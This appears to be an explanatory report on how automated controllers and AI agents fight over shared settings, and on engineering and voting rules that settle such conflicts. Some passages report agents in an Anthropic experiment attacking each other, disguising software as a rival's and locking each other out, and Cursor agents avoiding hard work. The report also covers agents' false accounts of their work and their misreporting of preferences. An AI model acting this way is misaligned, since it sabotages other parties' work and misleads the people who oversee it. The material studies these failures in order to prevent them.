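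Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that drives along a tilting beam. Their program received data from five runs of the vehicle, with random disturbances to its motion but no measurement errors. In 100 trials with different weights and targets, the relative error in the recovered quantities stayed below one part in a million. The trials took about a quarter of a second in total. They also prove that, with measurement noise, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

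Even with perfect measurements, a target can be impossible to identify if the observed states vary too little, as in the calm room, or if the agent gives some part of the state no weight. For example, if an agent gives a vehicle's speed no weight, any target speed would fit its behaviour. The weights are never fully identifiable, because doubling both Q and R leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Saturation also hides targets, because a heater stuck at its limit of 30 units behaves the same whether its owner wants 24 degrees or 30. The best time to infer targets is therefore early in a conflict, before the agents reach their limits. The method also requires data on the agent's efforts, not just the temperature.

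Each agent's best action depends on what the others do, so an observer has to estimate all their objectives together. In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) call this problem an *inverse dynamic game* and apply their method to simulated traffic, where drivers want different speeds and get in each other's way. The method searches for the objectives and paths that best explain the observations, accepting only combinations in which the paths form a Nash equilibrium.

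Many earlier methods checked the equilibrium conditions against the recorded data, so they needed complete records of every state and action. Peters and colleagues estimate the missing parts of the record along with the objectives, and report that this works better than existing methods when observations are noisy or incomplete. In *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022), a tracking agent uses a similar approach to infer another agent's goal from that agent's positions.

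These methods can reproduce behaviour perfectly without revealing the motive. In *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) simulated two players who both push one variable towards zero. From 20 recorded runs, they recovered each player's feedback rule to all four printed decimal places. They then looked for costs that would lead to those rules. Each player's cost had three weights, for the error, the player's own effort and the other player's effort, but the rules supplied only one equation per player to determine them. They sampled 1,000 possible sets of weights for each player, and all one million pairings of these sets fitted the recovered rules.

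The first player's actual weights were 2 on the error, 1 on its own effort and 0.5 on the other player's effort. Under the same equation, a player with an error weight of about 2.7 and no concern for the other's effort would behave identically. Observation therefore couldn't show whether the first player gave any weight to the other's effort. The players shared a target, so the result doesn't mean that different targets would be equally hard to recover. A monitor probably doesn't need the weights if it only has to know which agents want the value higher and which want it lower.

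### Mapping conflicts in radio networks

The most developed detection methods come from mobile networks, where researchers try to find conflicts between control programs before those conflicts do damage. Early systems set a normal range for each performance measure and, when a measure left its range, treated the most recent change to a setting as the cause. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues, 2026) says these systems relied on engineers already knowing which settings affected which measures. They would also miss any standoff that kept the measure within its range.

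Newer methods map the network as a *conflict graph*. Lines connect each program to the settings it can change and the measures it watches, and each setting to the measures it affects. In *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN*, Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2024) search this graph for direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. An implicit conflict, for example, appears as a chain in which one program's setting affects a measure that leads another program to change a different setting.

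Direct conflicts are easy to find, because programs must register the settings they want to control. It is harder to learn which settings affect which measures. Zolghadr and colleagues generated artificial data for four programs, seven settings and four measures, trained a neural network on it, and mapped the results by drawing a line between a setting and a measure wherever the learned correlation was above 0.5. With at least 450 samples and 600 rounds of training, the map was correct. With less training, chance correlations added false lines, and too high a cut-off removed real ones. They also warn of errors when a program registers for a measure but never uses it.

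Santos and colleagues tested a simpler learning method, which chooses its own cut-off, on the same artificial network with 10,000 samples. It also found every conflict with no false alarms, and it needed far fewer rounds of training. However, they trained it on the correct answers about which settings affect which measures. The operator of a real network wouldn't have those answers and would be using the method to find them.

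The data in the 2024 study was also easier to learn from than data from a real conflict, because the settings varied at random. In a standoff, the cooler's effort rises to match the heater's and the temperature stays at 22, so neither effort correlates with the temperature. A program that learned only from that record would conclude that the machines had no effect on the room.

Even a correct map shows only where a conflict is possible. A heater set to 20 degrees and a cooler set to 24 never work against each other, but their map would be the same if the targets were swapped and they did. *PACIFISTA* (2024) deals with this by measuring severity. It runs each program in a test environment, builds a statistical profile of its behaviour, and uses the profiles to find conflicts. It then reports how badly these conflicts affect the live network, so the operator can decide which programs to install.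 Its weakness, as Zolghadr and colleagues point out, is that the profiles depend on which tests someone chose and how realistic the test environment is. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a later system, GRAPHICA, which predicts all three types of conflict and identifies the program responsible.

### Language-model agents

Few of these methods have been tried on language-model agents. Paliskara and colleagues counted overrides in their experiment logs after the runs had finished, which shows that counting edits works when one researcher controls the whole environment. The cancelled share, the pause test, target inference and the robot arms' check have so far only been proposed for such agents.

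In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one backend, the agents detected the conflict themselves, took it for deliberate obstruction and attacked. An alarm that reports only "another agent is reversing your changes" could cause the same reaction. The alarm should also include the other agent's instructions, or at least name someone to contact.

A monitor can look for conflicts in language-model agents' instructions before the agents start. This would easily catch the conflict between three agents told to rewrite one program in three languages. It would be less likely to catch the one between the finance and support agents, whose instructions never mention servers. To find that conflict, the monitor would also need a map of what affects what, like the ones for radio networks.

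An agent's account of its work is weaker evidence than its actions. A bug can make the account false, as happened with CyberBot II's comments on Wikipedia, and some agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their software as a rival's. The server or database that the agents act on should therefore log their actions and keep a copy of the log where none of them can change it.

### When the agents have different owners

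A company can require all its own agents to use separate accounts and a common log. When the agents belong to different companies, each owner usually sees only its own agent's actions. The finance agent's log might show that it set the server count to 10 on forty occasions, but not who kept changing it back. Neither owner can calculate the share of changes that were cancelled, because each has only half the data.

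Owners may refuse to share full logs, which can contain customers' data and business plans, but they could find a conflict by sharing much less. Like the thermostats that report being stuck, each agent could tell a neutral party which setting it can't bring to its target and whether it wants that setting higher or lower. Two reports with opposite directions for the same setting would be enough to start an inquiry, and neither owner would have to reveal its target. This relies on honest reports, since an agent could falsely claim to be stuck in the hope of getting priority.

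Somebody also has to be able to find the other agent's owner. Under proposals for *agent identifiers*, each agent would present a credential whenever it acts on someone else's system. For this purpose, the credential would have to distinguish running copies of a model, since three copies can work for three different people. It would also have to lead to a person with the authority to stop the agent, though the owner's name could stay private if a registry can pass on a message.

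Wikipedia's bot accounts are a simple form of agent identifier, since they let editors complain to the right developer. An identifier helps only if the systems that agents act on refuse agents without one, and even then an agent could borrow or steal another's credential.

Shared incident records would show owners which combinations of agents tend to conflict. Owners can't learn this from one another now, because companies have little reason to publish a conflict that only wasted money. Supporters of such records often point to aviation, where investigators publish their findings for everyone who flies the same aircraft. A useful entry would give the shared quantity, the agents' instructions, how long the conflict lasted and what revealed it. The records would also have to include standoffs in which nothing broke.

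## Which engineering rules stop agents from fighting over a setting?

When agents fight over a setting, the quickest fix is usually a rule about which agent may act, when, and how strongly. Engineers have several such rules, most of them older than AI agents. The rules are easy to run because they don't weigh one target against another, but they still favour one of the targets or produce a value that nobody chose.

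### One owner

The simplest rule gives a setting one owner, such as the support agent for the number of servers, and makes every other agent ask.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, has a version of this rule. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, a page of its documentation, the server records which person or program manages each field of an object, such as the number of copies of a program to run. If one manager uses the "apply" command to change a field that another manager owns, the server rejects the request and reports a conflict. The rejected manager then has three options:

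- force the change, which makes it the field's only owner;
- remove the field from its own configuration and give up its claim;
- adopt the current value and become a joint owner.

One example in the documentation is close to the dispute over servers. A user has fixed the number of copies at three and then switches on an autoscaler, which adjusts the number between one and ten according to processor load. The user has to remove the number from the configuration so that it doesn't override the autoscaler. But if the user removes it before the autoscaler has written a number, the field has no owner and the server resets it to the default of one copy, which could make a busy service slow down or fail. The documentation suggests waiting until the server reports a conflict, which shows that the autoscaler has taken over, or keeping ownership of the field under a temporary name until then.

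Ownership in Kubernetes can still fail in two ways. An ordinary "update" command never fails because of a conflict, and it takes the field from its previous owner. The documentation also strongly recommends that automated controllers always force their changes to objects they own, because they might not be able to resolve a conflict. This works if each object has one controller, but if two controllers treat the same object as their own, each forces its value in turn, so the livelock continues and the recorded owner changes with every write.

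The rule also protects only the thing that somebody owns. The heater and the cooler already have one owner each, but they still fight over the temperature because nobody owns it. To end that fight, one thermostat would have to control both machines. The other occupant would then depend on the owner's goodwill, and if that thermostat broke, neither machine would respond.

### Priority

Some targets matter only when something is about to go wrong. Control Global's *The pitfalls and promise of override strategies* (2023), a trade magazine article, gives the example of a pump that draws liquid from a tank. One controller adjusts the pump's speed to hold the flow at its target. A second controller slows the pump if the tank runs low. Both send a speed to a *low selector*, which passes on the lower one.

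In the article's simulation, the tank fills at a rate of 50 per cent while the flow controller is set to draw 60 per cent, so the level falls and reaches the limit after about 120 seconds. The level controller then outputs a lower speed than the flow controller, and the pump runs at that lower speed. The flow controller misses its target, but the two controllers don't counteract each other, because only one command reaches the pump.

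The overridden controller must stop accumulating error. Otherwise, the level controller's request would climb to the maximum while the tank was well filled, and the tank could run dry before the request fell far enough for the selector to choose it. Engineers prevent this problem, called windup, with *tracking*: the overridden controller replaces its accumulated total with the speed the selector last passed on, then adds its gain times its current error. Its request therefore falls below the other controller's almost as soon as the level falls below the limit.

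Tracking can itself make the pump speed collapse, even when both controllers are adjusting it in the same direction. Suppose the flow is too high and the level too low, so both controllers call for a lower speed. In the article's example, the overridden controller subtracts 10 percentage points from the last speed. Its request is now the lower one, so the selector chooses it, and a second later the other controller does the same. The pump drops to its minimum speed in five seconds. A filter that slows the tracking signal prevents the collapse, though some abrupt steps can remain. Control Global recommends external-reset feedback instead, which also removes those steps.

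The finance agent's budget could work as a low selector, with the company running the smaller of two numbers: the servers the support agent requests and the ten the budget allows. A language-model agent might develop a similar kind of windup. If it asked for 14 servers and saw no change, it might ask for 20 and then 40, and a later budget increase would suddenly give it all 40. Telling the agent which number is in force, and why, would probably help.

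A selector works only if all the commands pass through one point. At Nagoya the pilot and the autopilot moved different surfaces, so Airbus's modification had to disconnect the autopilot. Priority also fails when two limits conflict. If the pump needs a minimum flow to avoid overheating and the tank is nearly empty, someone must have decided in advance whether to protect the pump or the tank.

### Droop

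Generators on one alternating-current network share a single frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America. Each has a *governor*, which increases the power driving the generator when the frequency is too low. A governor with integral action can hold a lone generator at exactly 60 Hz. *Turbine-Governors and Power-Frequency Control* (Birchfield, 2025) explains that two such governors on one network work against each other, like two thermostats with integral action, because their setpoints are never exactly equal. As a result, the frequency swings, and the generators don't share the load in proportion to their size.

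The remedy is *droop*, which lets each governor's target fall as its generator's output rises:

target = f₀ − m × P

Here f₀ is the target with no load, P is the output, and m is how much the target falls per unit of output. In Southern Illinois University's *Active Power Division Between Alternators* (2016), two 500-kilowatt generators each have a droop of 2 per cent, so their targets fall by 1.2 Hz between no load and full load, or 0.0024 Hz per kilowatt. Generator A supplies 100 kilowatts and generator B supplies 200, at 60 Hz.

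A's target with no load is 60.24 Hz and B's is 60.48 Hz. With integral control and no droop, the governors would fight over the frequency. With droop, A's target at 100 kilowatts is 60.24 − 0.24, and B's at 200 kilowatts is 60.48 − 0.48. Both equal 60 Hz, so neither governor has an error to correct. The only effect of the disagreement is that B supplies 100 kilowatts more than A. If customers use another 100 kilowatts, each generator supplies 50 more and the frequency falls to 59.88 Hz. If A fails, B supplies all 300 kilowatts at 59.76 Hz.

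Droop works well here because there is a load to share. But if the gap between the no-load targets reached 0.72 Hz, B would carry all 300 kilowatts and A none.

In still air, the two thermostats have no common task to divide. Suppose both use integral action with a droop of 0.1 degrees, so that each unit of effort lowers the heater's target and raises the cooler's by that amount. The escalation stops when each machine reaches 20 units, because both targets are then 22 degrees. Proportional controllers reach the same standoff, since a droop of m has the same effect as a gain of 1/m. Droop prevents the runaway, but each machine still uses 20 units of effort to cancel the other. A droop of one degree per unit would reduce that to 2 units, but the heater running alone would then stop at 23 degrees instead of 23.8.

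Droop always leaves some error. In one of Birchfield's examples, a network loses a generator that was supplying 85 megawatts. The two that remain, one twice the size of the other, both have a droop of 5 per cent. They replace about 57 and 28 megawatts, in proportion to their size, but the frequency settles at 59.66 Hz instead of 60 Hz. A small network can avoid this error by giving integral control to one generator and droop to the rest. That generator then absorbs every change in load until it reaches its limit.

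### Dead bands and limits

A *dead band* is a range of errors that a controller ignores. If both thermostats ignore errors of up to b degrees, the cooler starts above 20 + b and the heater below 24 − b. They never run together if b is at least 2, which is half the gap between the targets. With b at exactly 2, they hold the room at 22 degrees. Both occupants get a room two degrees from what they wanted, but the machines don't waste energy working against each other.

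Dead bands are most useful for unintended disagreements, such as those caused by slightly inaccurate sensors. Birchfield reports that the rules for the main Texas grid set a dead band of 0.034 Hz on either side of the target for steam and hydro turbines with mechanical governors, and 0.017 Hz for other generating units. Some governors respond to the full error as soon as it leaves the band, which can cause a sudden jump in power. Others respond only to the part of the error outside the band, so their response starts from zero. A dead band can't help if the acceptable ranges don't meet, or if there is no option between the targets, as with the agents that had to choose between Rust and Go.

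A cap on effort reduces how much effort agents spend fighting but doesn't end the fight, and it also weakens them when they are needed. If each thermostat may use at most 5 units and the weather cools the room by 10 degrees, the heater can bring it back only to 17 degrees.

A limit on how often agents can act suits software. Two agents that may each change a setting once a day can do little damage before somebody notices, but an urgent correction may also have to wait a day. For language-model agents, limiting the kinds of action they can take probably matters more. Preventing agents from changing each other's permissions would have avoided some of the lockouts in Anthropic's backend experiment, but the agents would still have disagreed about which language to use.

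### A master controller

A master controller sets the targets of the controllers below it. Electricity networks use one to correct the error that droop leaves. It measures the frequency and the power flowing in and out of its area, then adjusts the generators' targets. According to course notes from Iowa State University, this scheme, called *automatic generation control*, came from engineers at General Electric led by Nathan Cohn. The master has to be slower than the controllers below it, or it would react to errors they were already correcting. Governors respond within seconds, while in one of Birchfield's examples the frequency took about ten minutes to recover from a loss of 2,600 megawatts.

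A large network has several areas, each with its own master, and these could fight each other. They avoid this by correcting an *area control error*, which is

(actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10b × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The constant b is a negative number that represents the area's response in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. Suppose four equal areas each have a b of −50, and one loses 200 megawatts of generation. The frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, and the governors in each area add 50 megawatts. Three areas now export 50 megawatts more than scheduled, but the frequency term subtracts 50, so their error is zero and their masters do nothing. The fourth exports 150 megawatts less than scheduled, and subtracting 50 gives an error of −200, which equals the power it lost, so only its master responds.

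A master could set both thermostats in the room to 22 degrees. If both use integral action, this would stop the escalation, but they would keep working against each other by whatever amount had already built up, as the two motors on one shaft did. The master would have to reset both controllers or leave only one with integral action. It would also need a target, so somebody would still have to choose between the occupants' wishes.

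### Locks and transactions

Database engineers have long used methods called *concurrency control* to manage programs that read and write the same data at once. The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents need these methods too, and that many failures that look like poor communication are problems of timing.

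In a *stale read*, one agent reads a file and writes code that calls a function in it, while another agent renames that function. In a *lost update*, two agents read the same version of a file and fix different parts, and the later save erases the earlier fix. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application made by ByteDance. Language models make these errors more likely because they can spend minutes thinking between a read and a write, whereas a simple tool call takes milliseconds.

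Databases avoid these errors by grouping reads and writes into *transactions*, which take effect completely or not at all. *Isolation* is how well a transaction is protected from others running at the same time. At the *serializable* level, the result must be one that the agents could have reached by working one after another. Weaker levels let more agents work at once but allow some errors.

A *lock* isolates one agent's work by making other agents wait. *Optimistic control* lets all agents continue, then checks whether anything an agent read has changed. If it has, the agent discards its work and starts again. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better for language models, since a lock can block every other agent while one model runs, and a failed check can waste minutes of computing.

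In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these drawbacks on ten pairs of tasks designed to collide. Agents with no control finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents working one after another, but only 13 per cent of their runs ended correctly. Locks made the results far more reliable but caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, which left a speed gain of only 4 per cent. Optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per run, was 7 per cent slower than working one after another and used 83 per cent more tokens.

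The overhead depends heavily on the workload. Khan found that locking raised token use to up to 1.6 times the normal level with one model and 2.3 times with another, while a form of optimistic control added about 8 per cent on one workload. Yang and colleagues cite a test on coding tasks in which agents with separate copies of the files, merged after checks, scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for agents in a shared workspace and 57.2 per cent for a single agent.

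Agents can also misuse locks. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found that its agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and more prompting didn't help. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. The company tried optimistic control, which was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. It then divided the agents into planners and workers, an arrangement closer to a master controller. Anthropic has used locks for the narrower purpose of keeping two agents from working on the same problem. Each of its parallel coding agents claims a task by writing a small text file that names it.

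### Why a lock does not settle a disagreement

A lock controls the order of the writes but doesn't change the agents' targets. Suppose the finance agent locks the server setting, reads 14, writes 10 and releases the lock. The support agent then takes the lock, reads 10, writes 14 and releases it. Both agents used current information, and neither update was lost. The result is also serializable, because running the finance agent first and the support agent second gives 14. If both agents keep checking the setting, they can go on undoing each other's changes forever.

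Lyu and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. They assume that each agent starts from a state in which it can succeed, whatever order the agents run in. If the tasks don't allow that, Lyu and colleagues call the failure "one of specification, not of concurrency". The four main examples in the position paper also involve agents with compatible tasks.

CoAgent, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, shows how a fixed order can keep agents from repeatedly overturning each other's work. Agents work at the same time, and the system notifies an agent when another changes something it has read. The notified agent then repairs only the affected part of its work. If notices went in both directions, two agents could keep undoing each other's changes. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. Both write 4, and each new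 round of notices makes them halve the values again, to 2, then 1, and so on without end.

CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents at launch and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets x to 4 and stops. The second changes y from 4 to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if they had run one after the other. On the ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, but it gave correct results in about 5 per cent fewer runs.

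A ranking would also end the back-and-forth between the finance and support agents, but only by letting the agent later in the order set the final number of servers. The number the company runs would then depend on an order meant to prevent collisions.

### Language models that deadlock

Locks can cause deadlock in the narrower sense, where each agent holds something that another needs. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the standard illustration, the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. On every turn, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five take the left fork at once, no forks remain and nobody can eat.

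Each trial lasted up to 30 turns. It counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and nobody held two, or if the turns ran out before all the philosophers had eaten enough. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in deadlock when the agents couldn't send messages.

| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 25 |
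| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 0 |
| Random choice | 13 | 0 |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than a program that chose at random, though there were only 20 or 30 trials each and GPT-5.2's result could be due to chance. Copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same move, which causes the deadlock, and choosing at random breaks that symmetry. Newer models may do better. When the agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 failed mostly by waiting too much.

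Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all the agents acting at once. One round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate almost unchanged at 87 per cent. Three rounds reduced it to zero, and five rounds to 5 per cent. Giving the agents a memory of earlier turns made no clear difference. The agents seem to have needed time to respond to each other's plans before acting.

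In the dining philosophers problem, a short instruction worked as well as three rounds of messages. There were no deadlocks when even-numbered philosophers had to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. They ate 0.73 meals per turn under this rule, compared with 0.56 with three rounds of messages, but shared the meals less evenly. The fairness score was 0.41 under the rule and 0.69 with messages, where 1 means equal shares. Telling agents to wait a random time before acting also prevented deadlock, but they ate only 0.28 meals per turn.

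With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent and Llama's from 77 to 17. Part of this drop may come from how deadlock is defined, because a ten-philosopher table counts as deadlocked only if all ten forks are stuck at once or time runs out. But Gemini's philosophers also ate nearly four times as many meals each. This result isn't a reason to add agents to a conflict over one setting, because a larger table also has more forks, while the setting would still have only one value.

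The philosophers' goals are compatible because everyone can eat in turn. Three rounds of messages can settle who eats first, but the test doesn't show whether messages would help agents that want different values for the same setting.

### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is clearly responsible for the setting | Single ownership | The owner fails, or two agents both force changes |
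| One target is a safety limit | Priority, with tracking for the overridden controller | Two limits conflict |
| Agents share a load and their targets are close | Droop | The quantity settles away from its target |
| The principals can tolerate the gap between targets | Dead band | The quantity drifts within the band |
| Somebody can set one goal for the whole group | A slower master controller | The master fails or has the wrong goal |
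| The tasks are compatible but use the same data | Transactions, or a fixed order | Waiting, deadlocks and repeated work |
| Nobody yet knows why the agents are fighting | Limits on rate and permissions | Urgent changes arrive late |

If two principals have equal authority and want clearly different values, none of these rules gives a reason to prefer either, so a mediator has to choose one.

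## How should a mediator choose one value when the targets differ?

A mediator that has to rely on the agents' reports of their targets should usually choose the median, because no agent can bring the median closer to its target by lying. The mean gives every report some influence but rewards exaggeration. Neither rule accounts for how much each agent stands to lose. To account for this, the mediator has to let the agents bargain or make them pay for influence.

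Suppose five agents share a setting, and their targets are 10, 12, 20, 24 and 30. If they all report honestly, the mean is 19.2 and the median, the middle target, is 20. If the last agent reports 100 instead of 30, the mean rises to 33.2, which is above that agent's target. If it reports 84, the mean is exactly its target of 30. The median stays at 20 in both cases.

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives the example of office workers who each request a temperature for a shared air conditioner. If the machine uses the mean of their requests, each worker has a reason to exaggerate. The paper quotes the statistician Francis Galton, who complained in 1907 that the mean gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

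### When everyone exaggerates

Under the mean rule, an agent's best report is five times its target, minus the sum of the other four reports. If that number is outside the permitted range, the agent reports the nearest limit. The table shows a set of reports where no agent can gain by changing only its own.

| Target | Honest report | Strategic report, range 0 to 40 | Strategic report, range 0 to 100 |
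|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| **Mean** | 19.2 | 20 | 24 |

*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) proves that such a game always has exactly one equilibrium outcome. Every agent whose target is above that outcome reports the maximum, and every agent whose target is below it reports the minimum. Only an agent whose target equals the outcome can report something in between.

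The agents face no penalty for extreme reports, so they push their reports to the limits, as the integral controllers did with their efforts. The limits then determine the result. Raising the upper limit from 40 to 100 lets the agents that want high values report higher numbers, but the others still can't report below 0. With an upper limit of 1,000, the last agent would get exactly 30 by reporting 150 while the other four reported 0.

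When the room's two integral controllers are at full power, the temperature settles at the middle one of three numbers: the two targets and the temperature that full power on both sides would produce. Renault and Trannoy's formula for the mean rule also picks the middle number from the targets and some additional numbers. For five agents and a range of 0 to 40, the additional numbers are 8, 16, 24 and 32, which are the means when one, two, three or four agents report 40 and the rest report 0. The middle one of these four numbers and the five targets is 20. For a range of 0 to 100, the additional numbers are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the middle one of the nine is 24.

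Some sports try to discourage exaggeration by dropping the highest and lowest scores before taking the mean. This doesn't help in the example. With a range of 0 to 100, the agent with a target of 24 would report 72, and the trimmed mean would still be 24. Louis and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium that no group of agents could improve on together, every agent except possibly one still reports an extreme. This holds for every trimmed mean except the median, which drops all reports but the middle one.

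They also tested the three rules on 135 students in groups of five. Each student had a starting point between 1 and 100, and earned more the closer the group's choice came to it. Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. On average, the group's choice was 17.0 points from the middle student's starting point under the mean, 13.3 under the trimmed mean and 2.3 under the median. The differences would be smaller for typical groups, because the researchers mostly chose starting points for which the rules should give different results. The students could also see everyone's starting point and watch the votes change, which makes it easier to exaggerate by the right amount.

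### Why honesty works under the median

The case for the median requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each agent has one best value and, of any two values on the same side of it, always prefers the nearer. An agent may still dislike a value above its target more than one equally far below. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under these preferences, agents do best by reporting honestly when the median is chosen, and the median wins a majority vote against any other value.

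If the mediator chooses the median report, an agent can't bring the result closer to its target by lying, whether or not the other agents are honest. Suppose the median is 20 and an agent's target is 24. The agent can report anything from 20 upwards without changing the median, because the number of reports below 20 stays the same. A report below 20 may lower the median, taking it further from 24, but can't raise it. The reverse holds for agents with targets below 20, and an agent whose target is 20 already has what it wants.

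Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that there is essentially no other way to get this property. He considered rules that ask each agent only for its target and that meet three conditions:

- no agent can ever gain by lying (*strategy-proofness*);
- the result depends on the reports and not on who made them;
- no other value would be better for one agent without being worse for another.

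Every such rule takes the median of the agents' reports and some fixed reports that the designer adds in advance, which economists call *phantom voters*. There must be fewer phantom voters than agents.

A designer can use phantoms to make the rule more cautious. In the example, four phantoms at 0 would make the result 10, the lowest target, which might suit a setting where high values are dangerous. Phantoms at 8, 16, 24 and 32 would give 20, the same result the mean rule reaches when everyone exaggerates within the range 0 to 40. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the general formula for these positions, so a mediator can always get the mean rule's eventual result from honest reports.

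Two agents have no middle target, so the two thermostats need a phantom. With a phantom at 22, the mediator sets the room to 22 degrees, and with one at 18, it sets the room to 20. The phantom is a default that applies unless both occupants want the room warmer than it or both want the room cooler. The designer should choose the phantom before learning the targets, since it becomes the result whenever it lies between them.

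Preferences are not always single-peaked. A database whose copies vote on each change tolerates one failure with either three or four copies and two failures with five, so its owner may prefer both three and five to four. An agent with such preferences could gain by lying about its target even when the mediator chooses the median.

Language-model agents may also fail to see that honesty is best. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions and simulated school admissions, using rules that always make honest reports best. In sealed-bid auctions for items worth up to 49 dollars, the models bid an average of 0.5 to 5.3 dollars below the item's value to them. In the admissions test, a short explanation of why honesty was safe cut the average error in the models' rankings from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Instructions to plan ahead or think about other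 participants' beliefs made the results worse overall. More capable models were already close to honest. Agents can also exploit rules that reward lying. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that misreported their preferences under one such rule got better partners. A mediator that uses the median should therefore tell the agents plainly that exaggeration can't help them.

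### What the median leaves out

If the mediator picks the median, a majority that agrees on a value can ignore everyone else. If three agents want 10 and two want 30, the median is 10. Under the mean rule with a range of 0 to 40, the three would strategically report 0 and the two would report 40, giving 16, which is why Renault and Trannoy think the mean can protect minorities. But with a range of 0 to 100, the two agents could each report 75 and get 30 even if the other three reported 0. Renault and Trannoy therefore say the mean rule may need a cap on reports. They cite Spain and Italy, which limited the share of income tax that taxpayers could direct to the church.

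The median also ignores the size of each agent's loss. The agent that wants 10 may be protecting a store of medicines while the others care only about comfort, but its report counts the same as theirs. The mediator could give this agent extra votes if somebody already knows its target matters more. If the mediator asks the agents how much they care, they all have a reason to exaggerate.

Taking a separate median for each quantity can also fail when the quantities are linked. Suppose three agents divide a budget between three projects, and each wants all the money for a different project. The median for every project is zero, so no project gets any money. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) reviews research on rules for several quantities. Separate medians work when an agent's preference about one quantity doesn't depend on the others. They fail if, for example, an agent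 wants ten large servers but would want twenty if they were small. If it expects the median size to be small, it gains by asking for twenty.

The *uniform rule* is a good way to divide a budget when each agent cares only about its own share. Every agent receives what it asks for, up to a common ceiling. If the five agents want 10, 12, 20, 24 and 30 units but only 60 are available, the ceiling is about 12.7, and only the first two get everything they asked for. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* credits Sprumont and Ching with proving that this is the only efficient rule under which no agent gains by lying and the agents' identities don't affect the division.

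Groups of agents can't manipulate the median by lying together unless they can compensate each other. A group whose targets are all above the median can't raise it, and a group with targets on both sides can't move it without harming one of its members. But if the agent that wants 30 pays the one that wants 20 to report 30, the median rises to 24.

A principal can also shift the median without paying anyone, by adding agents. If the owner of the last agent runs two extra copies that report 30, the median of the seven reports is 24. With four extra copies, it is 30. The mediator therefore has to count principals rather than agents, which requires reliable identifiers.

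### Bargaining with the standoff as the fallback

Bargaining takes losses into account by comparing each possible deal with what happens if the talks fail. In the two-thermostat room, the standoff continues if they fail. Ending it reduces each owner's loss from 44 to 4, a gain of 40.

This leaves a lot to bargain over. Even if the cooler's owner gave in and accepted 24 degrees, he would lose 16 instead of 44. In 1950 John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' savings. In the room, the owners' combined loss can't be lower than 8, so their combined savings can't exceed 80. The product is largest when each owner saves 40, which they can do by leaving both machines off.

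Nash's solution favours the party that would do better in a fight. In the earlier case where the heater's owner lost half as much from the same effort, the standoff settled at 22.65 degrees, with losses of 38.5 for her and 77 for her neighbour. Nash's solution sets the room to about 22.6 degrees, with losses of about 2 for her and 6.8 for him. The deal removes almost all the waste but barely changes the temperature. Each owner therefore has a reason to buy a more efficient machine, or to claim that they would lose little by fighting.

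A mediator who can switch both machines off during the talks can change the fallback. The owners would then compare every proposal with a room at 22 degrees and no bill, and no deal would help one without hurting the other. The room would stay at 22, whoever had the more efficient machine. However, the outcome would then depend on the temperature the room happens to settle at with both machines off, instead of on which machine is stronger.

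### Side payments and auctions

Payments let an agent show that it has more at stake. Suppose both machines are off and the cooler's owner stores medicines, so his loss is ten times the squared error. Cooling the room from 22 to 21 degrees would cut his loss from 40 to 10, apart from a small cost for effort, and raise his neighbour's from 4 to 9. If they measure losses in dollars, he can pay his neighbour anything between 5 and about 30 dollars and leave both of them better off. The mediator only has to record the deal and make sure both sides keep it.

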